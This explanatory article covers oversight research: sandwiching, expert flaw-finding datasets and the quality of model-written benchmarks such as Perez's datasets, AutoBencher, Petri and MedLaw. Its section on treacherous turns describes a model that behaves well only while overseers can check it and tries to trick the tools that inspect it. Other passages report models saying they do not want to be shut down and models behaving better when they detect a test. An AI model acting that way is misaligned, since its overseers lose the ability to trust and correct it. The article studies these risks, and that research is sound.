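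Questions of value may have no correct answer to use as a reference. One reader of Cotra's proposal imagined non-experts who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support access to it. Sandwiching would treat the non-experts' view as a mistake to correct, even if neither group is mistaken.

### Marking known errors

A judge doesn't have to be better than the model if the researchers already know where the errors are. *FindTheFlaws* uses this idea. It consists of five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with notes by experts or the researchers on what is wrong. Recchia and colleagues built them in different ways:

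- For 319 medical exam questions, most of which an earlier GPT-4 model had got wrong, two clinicians separately answered the question and criticised the model's argument without seeing the key. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each. The researchers set aside 97 questions where neither clinician chose the official answer.
- For 191 of the GPQA Diamond questions, 20 specialists checked a correct solution and edited a deceptive one. They tried to make its errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with web access, and recorded the first wrong step.
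- For 95 questions from TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, science and finance, GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution. The researchers then checked that the error was real and where the model claimed it was.
- For 648 programming problems, half the programs contained a bug that test cases had confirmed. Two programmers judged each program, then criticised one argument that it worked and another that it didn't.
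- For 113 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts reviewed every sentence of four model-written arguments. A sentence counted as flawed only if at least two of them objected.

These notes let researchers check whether an overseer rejected a bad solution for the right reason. If a judge rejects a faulty program because of a harmless line of code, most oversight experiments would record a success, but the judge will probably approve the next faulty program that lacks that line. In Recchia and colleagues' 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at telling correct GPQA solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

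The table compares the best model on each task with human experts. The first pair of columns gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a judge approves flawed work or rejects correct work. The second pair gives the percentage of flaws correctly identified. A Claude model graded this by comparing each description of a flaw with an expert's.

| Material | Correct or flawed, best model | Correct or flawed, experts | Flaw identified, best model | Flaw identified, experts |
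|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Right verdict on a program, wrong reasons | not tested | not tested | 40% | 26% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

Experts lead in a few areas, but never by more than the margin of error. Their clearest advantage was in Lojban, where they beat every model except OpenAI's o3. The paper's original version, from March 2025, reported that experts outperformed the top models on some tasks. The strongest models it tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and the later version added o3 and Claude Opus 4. Since o3 and Claude Opus 4 are now far behind the best systems, experts have probably lost any remaining lead.

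The medical result understates the experts' ability. The baseline was a single clinician, and most of the clinicians had trained in Britain while the exam was American. A panel might have done much better. The row on right verdicts with wrong reasons is more worrying, because experts often disagreed about what was wrong. Annotators also found faults in the argument for the correct verdict in 323 of the 648 programming problems. People and models both tend to miss bad reasoning when its conclusion is right.

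Recchia and colleagues had no human baseline for the GPQA and TheoremQA solutions, so they gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to identify the first error. Its answer matched the recorded error 78.5% of the time on GPQA, compared with 69.1% for the best model without the correct solution. On TheoremQA the figures were 90.5% and 87.4%. Access to the correct solution partly substituted for greater ability, which suggests that researchers can keep using such material after models pass the experts.

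It remains most useful for artificial sandwiching, with a model such as Llama 3.3 70B as the weak overseer. The inserted errors may also differ from those a deceptive model would choose. A specialist who tries to convince a stranger of a wrong chemistry answer imitates such a model reasonably well, but can only hide errors that specialists can think of.

### Specialists who can only say no

All these references rely on someone having once known the right answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask what researchers can do when nobody knows it. Their approach uses experts' ability to rule answers out. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart isn't the problem.

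Suppose a model sorts difficult cases into four groups: diseases of the heart, lungs, gut or nervous system. Each group has one specialist. For each case, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the disease belongs to their field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the correct group. If the specialist says no, they can rule out one wrong group, and each of the three wrong groups is equally likely to be the one ruled out because the specialist was picked at random.

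Now suppose there are 300 cases where the specialist said no, and in 20 of them the model had chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. Any wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being caught like this. The 20 caught answers therefore imply about 60 wrong answers in total, or an accuracy of 80%. In general, with K options:

Estimated accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers caught

This estimate is correct on average, but noisier than one based on full answers. With four options and a model that is right 80% of the time, researchers need 3.5 "no" answers to get as much information about its accuracy as one full answer gives. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, they need 71. Yin and colleagues had this problem when a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the smaller version of that dataset, the estimate had a standard deviation of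 about 16 percentage points, too large to be useful.

The method works better when there are few options and the model is accurate. If some full answers are available, researchers can combine the estimate from those with the estimate from the "no" answers, giving more weight to the less noisy one. On a set of medical abstracts, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.96 points with full answers alone to 0.73. Yin and colleagues also used the "no" answers to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

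No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the "no" answers from existing answer keys, so they were all correct. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula multiplies the effect of those mistakes. If a model is always right but 2% of the "no" answers are wrong, the model's answer will have been ruled out in 2% of cases, and with four options its estimated accuracy will be 94%. That error is larger than the gap between Astra's GPQA score and 100%. The researchers acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and they point to existing methods for handling such labels.

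The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. Such a list can be made for some open-ended problems. When a large piece of software fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies in theirs. Making one is much harder for a research plan or a piece of advice. The estimate also applies to a whole batch of answers rather than to each one. In the example above, the researchers know that about 60 answers are wrong but can identify only 20 of them. This is enough to compare two oversight techniques at the end of a sandwiching experiment, but not to tell a particular patient whether the model's diagnosis was right.

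### The case for extrapolating

Even with a good reference, a sandwiching experiment can only test models whose work someone can still check. But Cotra saw no particular reason for a technique to stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better, provided the technique contained none of the experts' knowledge and worked in several fields. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she also asked researchers to show that the human work wouldn't grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer to judge.

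She was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching after she wrote about how naive ways of training AI could end in a takeover. But an argument about models slightly better than the experts can't simply be extended step by step to models far better than them, because several conditions could change along the way. Three people who read her proposal in 2021 named some of these conditions.

### A model that behaves only while someone can check it

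Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected. He thought it could be useful to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check its work, provided the system doesn't anticipate the second group. A medical model that expects doctors to review its advice has a reason to give good advice during the experiment, even if it would switch to bad advice once doctors could no longer tell the difference. AI safety researchers call such a switch a treacherous turn.

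Yudkowsky listed other conditions that might hold in the experiment but not later. The model might not yet understand human psychology well enough to manipulate its overseers. Researchers might have trained it only lightly against their judgements, or tested it in situations like those in its training. He wanted anyone reporting a success to state such conditions.

There was already evidence that the amount of training matters. Cotra described work by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained a model to write summaries that people would rate highly. When they trained it too heavily to maximise predicted ratings, it produced strange, repetitive and sometimes offensive summaries. They solved the problem by penalising the model for differing too much from summaries people had written. A sandwiching experiment with light training could have missed the problem.

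Cotra accepted that treachery was a weakness of her proposal, and said she was very unsure how much near-term work would help with it. She expected smaller cases that researchers could find and study to come before full-scale treachery. She also thought that a significant part of the risk came from more ordinary failures, which this work was better suited to address. Most other research at the time, in her view, didn't address treachery either.

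The first reply depends on the smaller cases being visible. A clumsy attempt to mislead doctors would show up in a sandwiching experiment, which is a good reason to run one. But if researchers then change the training until no more attempts appear, they can't tell from the experiment whether they have removed the dishonesty or only the attempts they could detect.

Yudkowsky and Hubinger therefore preferred research on what models are thinking, rather than only on what they say. Hubinger thought that once a model is actively trying to trick the tools for inspecting it, "we've already lost". He thought researchers should instead use those tools during training to avoid producing such a model. Cotra said this made her more positive about the approach, though she was wary of selecting models because they looked good to the available tools.

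Hubinger also worried that projects like improving medical advice would consist mostly of engineering that taught researchers little about alignment. He preferred that people work directly on getting models to answer truthfully. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check that researchers had picked a hard enough problem. She feared that researchers told to make models honest would spend their time correcting errors that people can already notice. Hubinger found this persuasive, but still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

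### Work that looks good without being good

John Wentworth, the early reader who doubted that sandwiching had a general solution, thought the most likely failure was a system whose work looks good to its supervisors but isn't. He expected projects judged only by human feedback to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because investors and engineers would be fooled in the same way as the people giving feedback. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger, but she thought successful sandwiching would impress machine-learning researchers more than ordinary training on feedback, giving people a reason to attempt the harder problem.

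Wentworth singled out sandwiching as the part of her proposal that addressed this failure. If the experts who check the work at the end are good enough, they can tell sound work from work that only looks sound. His objection therefore becomes harder to answer as experts lose their margin over models on tests like GPQA.

He also thought centuries of experience with lawyers showed how hard the problem was. He had already given the example of the business owner's contract, and he added a home buyer who relies on an honest mortgage salesman, and a product designer who can't code working with an engineer who doesn't understand what the designer wants. In his experience, a designer who could also code did far better. Cotra thought few people had yet worked on the problem with AI, so nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

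Another reader suggested that the business owner might do as well as an expert after a year of studying the law. That would usually be impractical, but a large team of AI systems, each handling a small part of the question, might achieve something similar. Cotra also hoped this would work but said it wasn't guaranteed.

The comparison with lawyers also leaves out some things that people can do only with a model. For example, participants in the 2022 experiment could erase the assistant's memory and ask it the same question again. But this helps only if the model's mistakes are inconsistent, so it weakens Wentworth's argument without refuting it.

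Another difficulty is that a model can get an answer right without being able to explain it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a debater asked which word is most likely to come next in a document. The model may pick the right word using thousands of small patterns that it can't put into an argument, while a less likely word is easy to defend. Training by debate could then reward the less likely word. The more a model's skill depends on such patterns, the less we can infer about that skill from a success on explainable problems.

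### What a success or a failure would show

Suppose that people with no medical training use an oversight technique to supervise a model, and doctors find its advice as good as what they could have got from the model themselves. This would show that the technique can draw out the model's medical knowledge. If the technique then worked at the first attempt in law and engineering, we could reasonably expect it to work with a slightly better model of the same kind. But these experiments would not test the technique on a model that behaves differently when nobody can check it, or on problems that people can't understand even with help, so we couldn't conclude that it would work there.

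A failure in a sandwiching test supports a firmer conclusion than a success. If a technique can't get good answers from a model that isn't deceptive, on questions whose answers are known, nobody should rely on it to supervise a stronger model. But the failure may be due to the assistant rather than the technique. Debate helped human judges when GPT-4 Turbo argued, for example, but not when GPT-4 did. A technique that fails should therefore not be used until someone shows that it works with a better assistant. Even a technique that succeeds needs to be tested again each time the model it supervises improves.

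## How do language models write benchmarks, and how good are the questions?

Retesting an oversight technique with every new model takes a lot of questions, and experts write them slowly, so many researchers now have a language model write them. A model-written benchmark is a test whose questions, answers or both come from a language model, called the generator. By one 2024 estimate, about 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in a public database contained model-written questions.

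Questions written by language models are mostly sound when an ordinary person can judge them, such as questions about whether someone wants power. There is much weaker evidence that they are sound in subjects like law, where checking an answer takes nearly as much expertise as writing it.

### From a source text to a scored test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether chatbots understand its rules on patient consent. It could build a test in five steps:

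1. The developers decide what to test. They either describe a behaviour or choose a source text that contains the answers, in this case the hospital's consent policy. YourBench, an open-source tool from 2025, also starts from documents that the user supplies.
2. The generator writes questions. Its prompt contains a passage from the policy, some instructions and often a few handwritten examples. Developers usually ask for far more questions than they need.
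3. The developers obtain an answer to each question. The generator can write the answer together with the question, or the developers can fix the answer first and ask for a question that fits it. In mathematics, a computer can calculate the answer. A question and its answer make up an item, and all the answers together form the answer key.
4. A model filters the items. It estimates whether each answer is right and whether the question is relevant, and the developers keep the items with the best scores.
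5. People check a sample of what is left.

A filter is less effective when it makes many of the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 items and 100 of them have wrong answers. If the filter removes 80 of those, along with 90 of the 900 sound items, 2.4% of the remaining answers are wrong. If it removes only 40 of the wrong items and the same 90 sound ones, the figure is 6.9%. Goel and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to expect the second case fairly often.

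Experts can also screen the source material before the generator writes any questions. For a 2025 benchmark on Chinese rules about human reproduction, ten ethics students extracted 194 articles from six sets of regulations. Two specialists in medical ethics then cut these to 168, which became the basis for the questions. This screening prevents questions based on unsuitable rules, but the generator can still misinterpret a suitable one.

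### Perez and the 154 datasets

Early attempts to have small models such as GPT-2 write evaluations failed. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) showed that larger models could write them on a large scale. The researchers, most of them then at Anthropic, first released the work in 2022. Their 154 datasets test model behavior related to personality, politics, ethics, social bias and risks from advanced AI.

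The researchers' simplest method needed only a short description of a person, such as "is agreeable". The generator listed first-person statements that this person would agree with and others would not. They then swapped "agree" and "disagree" in the prompt to get statements for the other side. Because the prompt fixed the answer in advance, every statement came with a label. The researchers collected 5,000 statements for each label.

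The researchers filtered the statements with a second model, a preference model that predicts which of two replies people would find more helpful. They showed it each statement with two possible replies, one saying that the agreeable person would agree and the other that they would disagree. The more strongly it favoured the expected reply, the more confident the researchers were in the label. They kept up to 500 statements for each label, then asked the models under test whether each statement was something they would say.

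Perez and colleagues put more human effort into the harder kinds of test, and had crowdworkers check samples of the results.

| Kind of test | How the researchers made it | What crowdworkers found |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no statements on 133 behaviours | A short description of each behaviour | 95.5% of labels right, 94.5% unambiguous |
| Whether a model repeats a user's views | Model-written user biographies added to survey questions | 93% of labels right |
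| Multiple-choice questions on AI risk | Ten handwritten examples per behaviour, then the best 500 of 60,000 candidates for each of the two answer positions | Quality close to human-written questions, sometimes higher |
| Sentences that test for gender bias | Several rounds of writing and filtering, which took 40 hours to develop | Each of five requirements met 97% to 100% of the time |

The datasets revealed previously undocumented behaviours. For example, on more than 90% of the questions about philosophy and language research, the largest models gave the answer that matched the user's stated view. Models with more training on human feedback were also more likely to say that they did not want to be shut down. Perez and colleagues warn that a model may produce such statements only because similar sentences were common in its training text. So even a correctly labelled question may not measure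 what a model would do.

The researchers compared model-written tests with human-written ones in two cases. For the AI-risk questions, crowdworkers wrote between 300 and 1,000 questions per behaviour, following instructions similar to those given to the model, and workers then rated 100 questions from each set. The original, human-written gender-bias test had only 60 sentences. The model-written version had 3,000 and gave similar results with smaller margins of error, which let the researchers see that training on human feedback weakened the models' gender stereotypes.

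Most of the failures were in what the questions covered. The generator wrote poor questions about subjects it did not understand well, such as cryptography, and the filter tended to keep obvious examples. In one case, the researchers asked for statements that would separate people who share the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs from people who don't. Almost anyone would reject many of the statements written for the second group, such as "I support slavery". The labels were right, since Parfit would have disagreed with those statements, but the test could not separate his followers from most other people.

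Perez and colleagues also expected their method to be less useful for testing knowledge and skill, because a model can't write a reliable answer key for questions it can't answer. The 95.5% figure therefore applies to questions about attitudes, which crowdworkers can judge as well as experts can, and isn't evidence that a model can write a sound law exam.

### What an audit found in the same questions

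In 2024, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, audited the 24,500 AI-risk questions from this project. People had written roughly a third of the questions and a model had written the rest, on the same 16 topics. If both sets measured the same thing, a model tested on them should have given similar answers to both.

Models often scored differently on human-written and model-written questions. The average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so a developer could have called the same model safe or dangerous depending on which set they used.

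However, the auditors also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were reversed. If the comparison used the reversed key for the model-written questions, correcting it would change the 88% to 12% and shrink the gap from 63 points to 13. The extreme case would then be much less alarming as evidence about how models write questions. It would also show that a single labelling error can badly distort a comparison even when the questions are fine.

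Other defects were easier to see. Some model-written items had no question, some contained several, and some appeared more than ten times. A few gave away the answer, for instance by adding "(CORRECT)" to one of the options. The auditors thought the generator had probably learned this from its training text and was not trying to help other models pass. They warned that a future model might leave such hints deliberately, and said developers should remove them whatever the cause.

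The human-written questions scored lower than the model-written ones when the auditors had GPT-4o mini grade every question from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity, correct labels and realism. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the examples written by Anthropic's researchers 7.5 and the crowdworkers' questions 7.2. These grades come from another language model applying the auditors' idea of a good question, so they don't prove that the model-written set was better. But they match what the auditors saw when they read samples, and the earlier finding by Perez and colleagues that model-written questions are sometimes better than human-written ones.

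The two sets also covered different topics. A simple classifier could tell them apart with 99% accuracy from numerical summaries of their content, although the auditors found this hard to do by reading. When the auditors generated new questions with a 2024 model and told it which topics the crowdworkers had written about, the gap in models' answers fell to two or three points. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have come from the choice of topics, which a benchmark developer can change without knowing which set was right.

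The auditors added a check they call limit testing. A model answers each question three times: normally, as a power-seeking system would, and as the opposite kind of system would. If its answer never changes, the question is probably confusing, wrongly labelled or so extreme that the model always refuses. This is an easy way to find bad questions about attitudes. It doesn't work for questions about knowledge, because telling a model to be as knowledgeable as possible won't help it recall a fact it never learned.

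### Searching for difficult questions

A generator that writes from memory tends to pick familiar topics and write questions that other models find easy. ChatGPT scored over 97% on one such benchmark, LM-Examiner. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, deal with this by stating in advance what a good benchmark should be like and then searching for topics that fit. They measure three properties:

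- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is how far models' scores lie from their average.
- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' scores and the scores that older benchmarks would predict.

If three models score 90%, 70% and 50%, the difficulty is 0.10. Their average is 70%, and they are 20, 0 and 20 points away from it, so separability is about 0.13. Novelty would be close to zero if the older benchmarks had already put the three models in that order. The search looks for the topic with the highest value of:

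Novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Li and colleagues also required each topic to matter to people. For history, economics and science, the topic had to have a related Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.

In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, and another model tries to answer them. GPT-4 is then given the scores and proposes topics that should be harder. After eight rounds, the researchers compare all the topics on the three properties and have GPT-4 write a larger test on the best one. A run costs about $15.

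GPT-4 can write questions that are too hard for it to answer because, when writing them, it has help that the tested model lacks. It reads Wikipedia articles for history questions, writes code to calculate the answers to mathematics questions, and writes questions for other languages in English, then uses a translation system. This resembles the debate experiments in which only the debaters could read the story, except that here the writer of the test has the extra information.

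The table compares the results with human-written benchmarks such as MMLU.

| Subject | Best model's error rate, human-written | Best model's error rate, AutoBencher | Novelty, human-written | Novelty, AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 44.0% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Economics | 5.6% | 32.1% | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Science | 40.0% | 47.5% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Other languages | 60.6% | 11.3% | 0.24 | 0.57 |
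| Mathematics | 38.6% | 51.4% | 0.24 | 0.84 |

Li and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the improvements hold in every subject. The AI-written questions in other languages were much easier than the human-written ones, and the AI-written mathematics questions separated the models less well (0.122 against 0.178). The gain in novelty is more consistent. Google's Gemini Pro, for example, ranked about sixth on the older economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

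Searching for questions that models get wrong can also turn up questions where the answer key is wrong, because a model appears to fail those too. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and a model correctly answers 90% of the remaining questions. It will miss 9.5% of the test through its own mistakes and be marked wrong on another 5% because of errors in the key, so about a third of its apparent failures are errors in the test. A search that favours difficult topics could collect these errors.

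AutoBencher seems to have mostly avoided this. Online workers judged about 5% of its reference answers to be wrong, from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7.2% in science. In history, they judged 6.7% to be wrong, while the best model missed 44% of the questions. Even if the model missed every question with a wrong reference answer, those questions would explain only about 15% of its failures. This assumes the workers noticed the errors, which is less certain for questions about prehistoric carbon ratios than for arithmetic.

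A question can be flawed even when its answer is correct. For the topic "probability of two dependent events", one of the published samples asks for the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then getting tails on a coin. The answer, 1/12, is correct, but the die doesn't affect the coin, so the question doesn't test dependent events. Another asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea creatures, during a mass extinction. The answer key describes an earlier wave of extinctions, 10 million years before the main event, so a knowledgeable person could easily give a different answer and be marked wrong.

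Li and colleagues used the same search to find harmful requests that models fail to refuse. The search needed no source text, since the correct response is always to decline. Models failed to refuse these requests 38% of the time on average, compared with 28% for HarmBench, an established safety benchmark. Human raters agreed that 98.4% of the requests were harmful. The search found whole categories of weakness, such as requests disguised as questions about past disasters.

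### Tests without an answer key

Some newer tools test models through conversations instead of a fixed list of questions. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test how models behave over many turns. An AI agent plays the user and simulates the tools that the tested model can call, and Petri then scores and summarises the model's behaviour. A researcher can test an idea about a model with minutes of work.

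Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, generates tests for one chosen behaviour, while Petri explores a wider range of behaviours from scenarios that a user specifies. Anthropic built Bloom because evaluations take a long time to develop and can soon become useless if new models train on the questions or become too capable for the questions to challenge them. Generating new tests on demand reduces both problems.

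Scenarios written by a model can look artificial, and if the model being tested notices that it is in a test, it may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this in January, along with 70 new scenarios. Petri 3.0 followed in May with an add-on called Dish. Anthropic explained, when it handed Petri over to the independent nonprofit Meridian Labs, that Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

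These tools change what people have to check. A crowdworker could verify one of Perez and colleagues' labels by reading a sentence, but Petri has no answer key, so a checker has to read a whole conversation and decide whether the score is fair. A realistic scenario is of little use if it is graded badly, so the quality of the test depends on both the model that runs the conversation and the model that grades it.

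### MedLaw

MedLaw applies the pipeline to a subject that does need experts. It is part of the 2024 preprint on ethical benchmarks mentioned at the start, and Kirch (2024) presented a benchmark of the same name and design in a master's thesis at Utrecht University. The idea is that the law has settled many ethical dilemmas in medicine, so a model can turn legal rules into questions with known answers.

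The researchers scanned an overview of Austrian medical law and gave GPT-4 excerpts from it, together with example questions. GPT-4 wrote each dilemma, its two options and the answer. In one dilemma, a drug company offers a trainee doctor a large sum for detailed notes on complicated procedures. The right answer is to refuse in order to protect patients' confidentiality, even though selling the notes might help develop new drugs.

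Five final-year law students who specialised in medical law then rated 12 of the questions. Each student read six, which makes 30 ratings in all:

- The average rating was 3.51 out of 5.
- In 80% of the ratings, the student thought that the question reflected the source text.
- In 57%, the student thought that the answer was not wrong.
- In 13%, the student thought that the answer was wrong.
- In 30%, the student thought that the right answer was very ambiguous.

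So in 43% of the ratings a student found the answer either wrong or unclear, compared with about 5% wrong answers in the tests by Perez and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. The sample sizes differ greatly, and 12 questions are too few to establish much about the rest. Still, a higher rate is unsurprising, since legal answers depend on details that a short excerpt may leave out. In one question, a minor wanted to donate an organ. Austrian law forbids this, but the excerpt GPT-4 received did not mention it.

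The students commented that most answers were right and that the errors were in the details. Some of their other replies suggest the survey was unclear. In a third of the replies, students called ethics and law entirely independent, yet in every reply they agreed that the two overlap.

The preprint is also inconsistent about how many questions there were. In one place it reports that GPT-4 generated 170 and that the students "verified" them, although they saw only 12. In another it says GPT-4 generated 221, and a table lists 171 questions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The analysis used 106. The preprint says the others were excluded because not all models had answered them correctly, but this can't be meant literally, because every model would then have scored 100%. They were probably excluded because some answers did not follow the required format. Mistral, the weakest model, had usable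 answers to only 111 questions, so it accounted for most of the exclusions. If it failed more often on long or complicated dilemmas, dropping them made the test easier for all the models.

### Why MedLaw couldn't rank the models

The researchers gave the 106 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral and Mixtral, and found no significant differences among them. Their fitted estimates of the chance of answering a typical question correctly were about 95% for GPT-3.5 and about 98% for GPT-4. This difference may be real, but it amounts to about three questions on a test this short. The researchers attributed the lack of significant differences to a ceiling effect, in which a test is so easy that nearly all models score near the top and their differences don't show.

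The preprint's other benchmark did separate the models. It uses 87 exercises from training material for doctors, who have to sort the victims of a disaster by how urgently they need care. On a typical exercise, GPT-3.5 had about a 55% chance of being right and GPT-4 about 76%, a significant difference. In *TRIAGE*, Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024) present this kind of test as a more realistic alternative to benchmarks that rely on annotators, because medical professionals designed the dilemmas and their solutions. But the two benchmarks also differ in how easy the answers are to guess. The triage exercises have four options, none of them obviously unethical, whereas most people who know no Austrian law would still guess that a doctor shouldn't sell confidential notes.

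Some of the models also scored above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the students' ratings. If 13% of the answers in the whole key were wrong, a lawyer who answered every question correctly would score 87%. The 12 rated questions may have been unusually bad, or the models may have agreed with GPT-4's key even where it was wrong, so a higher score on MedLaw does not clearly mean more correct answers.

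The researchers found bigger differences when they told the models to play an unethical character, such as a doctor's assistant who cares only about profit. The figures below are calculated from their fitted estimates in a separate analysis, so the first column differs from the results above.

| Chance of a right answer on a typical question | No character | Profit-driven doctor's assistant | Unethical healthcare assistant |
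|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 41% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83% | 72% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81% | 74% | 74% |
| Mixtral | 87% | 35% | 55% |
| Mistral | 71% | 38% | 64% |

The Claude models scored an estimated 72% to 75% in character, below the 87% GPT-3.5 scored normally, although the preprint concludes that they did better. Their scores did fall far less than those of the other models. GPT-4's fell the furthest, which the researchers suspect is because it follows instructions well, including bad ones. They add that its scores are hard to interpret because it wrote the test (self-bias) and may have drawn on memorised material (leakage).

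These results make MedLaw more useful for testing whether a model follows obvious rules under pressure than for testing medical ethics. When the right answer is easy, a wrong one is probably due to the character rather than ignorance.

### Is this sandwiching?

The preprint describes MedLaw as a benchmark that GPT-4 created and annotated "using the sandwiching paradigm", and so as a proof of concept for scalable benchmarking. The citation for that phrase leads to a paper on classifying heartbeats, and Bowman and colleagues' paper is the next entry in the reference list. The work somewhat resembles sandwiching, since a researcher without stated legal training used a model that probably knew more law, and people with legal training judged part of the result, but it lacks most of the sandwiching design.

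| | Sandwiching | MedLaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the model | Non-experts, who question it and check its work | Nobody, once the researchers had written the prompt |
| Expert knowledge during the work | None, not even a textbook | Excerpts from a professional overview of the law |
| Who judges the result | Experts who took no part | Five law students, on 12 questions |
| What they compare it with | The model alone and expert supervision | Nothing |
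| What happens next | Researchers revise the technique and try again | No second round |

The most important gap, in the first row, is that no non-expert cross-examined GPT-4, rejected weak dilemmas or decided when the set was good enough. GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answers, so the students' ratings measure its unsupervised work.

Giving GPT-4 the legal text was sensible for building a benchmark, but it breaks the strictest rule of sandwiching. If the answers had been good, that might have been due to the lawyers who wrote the book. The reference group was also weak, because the students, whom the preprint calls experts, had not finished their degrees and rated only a small part of the test. By contrast, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Medical Ethics from Knowledge to Practice*, had medical experts validate all 3,648 questions in their benchmark.

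Even if we accept the label, the outcome looks more like a failure than a proof of concept, because the raters judged only 57% of the answers to be free of faults.

The other projects come no closer to a sandwiching test. Perez and colleagues compared model-written questions with human-written ones, which MedLaw's researchers did not do. But crowdworkers could judge those questions without help, so there was no gap in expertise to overcome. Li and colleagues gave their generator extra information and had online workers check the answers, but did not test whether those workers could catch the errors that a historian or a geologist would.

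A real sandwiching test of benchmark writing would be fairly easy to design. People with no legal training would write a set of dilemmas with a model, stopping when they were confident in the answers. They could question the model however they liked but couldn't use law books. Lawyers would then rate these questions, mixed with questions the model had written alone and questions other lawyers had written with its help, without knowing which were which. If the non-lawyers' questions had fewer errors than the model's own, their supervision would have helped. The ratings would also show whether the non-lawyers' confidence was justified.

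## Does a benchmark favour the model that wrote it?

A benchmark often favours the model that wrote it, and by enough to change which of several strong models ranks first. Self-bias is the advantage a generator gains on a benchmark it wrote, compared with its standing on independent tests. It usually has little effect on the order of models that played no part in writing the benchmark, though it can help models closely related to the generator.

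A model that writes a benchmark can gain an advantage on it in three ways. It chooses and words the questions, so it may write about what it knows in a style that suits it. If it also writes the answer key, its own mistakes count as right answers. And if the questions are open-ended, the developers may have the same model grade the answers, including its own. A benchmark can avoid one of these problems and still have another. In AutoBencher, for example, GPT-4 wrote the history questions from Wikipedia articles, which limits mistakes in the answer key, but it still chose the topics.

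### When the generator's mistakes become the answer key

Suppose a model writes the answer key for 100 four-option questions and gets 85 right. Three models then take the test.

The generator gives the same answers again. It scores 100%, although 15 of its answers are wrong.

A better model is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the generator's. It matches the key when both are right, which happens on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, and they choose the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 0.5%. The better model scores 77%.

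A relative of the generator, perhaps another model from the same company, is also right 85% of the time. It repeats 10 of the generator's 15 mistakes exactly, and each model makes five more on questions that the other gets right. They disagree only on those 10 questions, so the relative scores 90%.

| Model | Answers that are really right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | 90% | 77% |
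| Generator | 85% | 100% |
| Relative of the generator | 85% | 90% |

The best model ranks last, and even a person who answered every question correctly would score only 85%, because the answer key is wrong on the other 15%. A longer test wouldn't help, since a key with 10,000 answers would contain the same share of mistakes.

Real models don't always repeat their answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, prove that they still gain on average. They compare the average score of T models when each answers against its own key with the average when any of the T models may have written the key. If p_i(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, the difference is:

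Average gain = 1 ÷ (2T²) × the sum of (p_i(y) − p_j(y))² over all i, j and y

Because squares can't be negative, the models' average score is never lower with their own keys than with each other's, and the advantage grows as their answers differ more. An individual model can still score lower with its own key. For example, a model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% matches its own key 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but would match 60% of the time if the key came from a model that always picks A.

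### How large is the advantage?

To measure self-bias, Yuan and colleagues first divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. This allows for some tests being harder than others. Then:

Self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on a human-written benchmark

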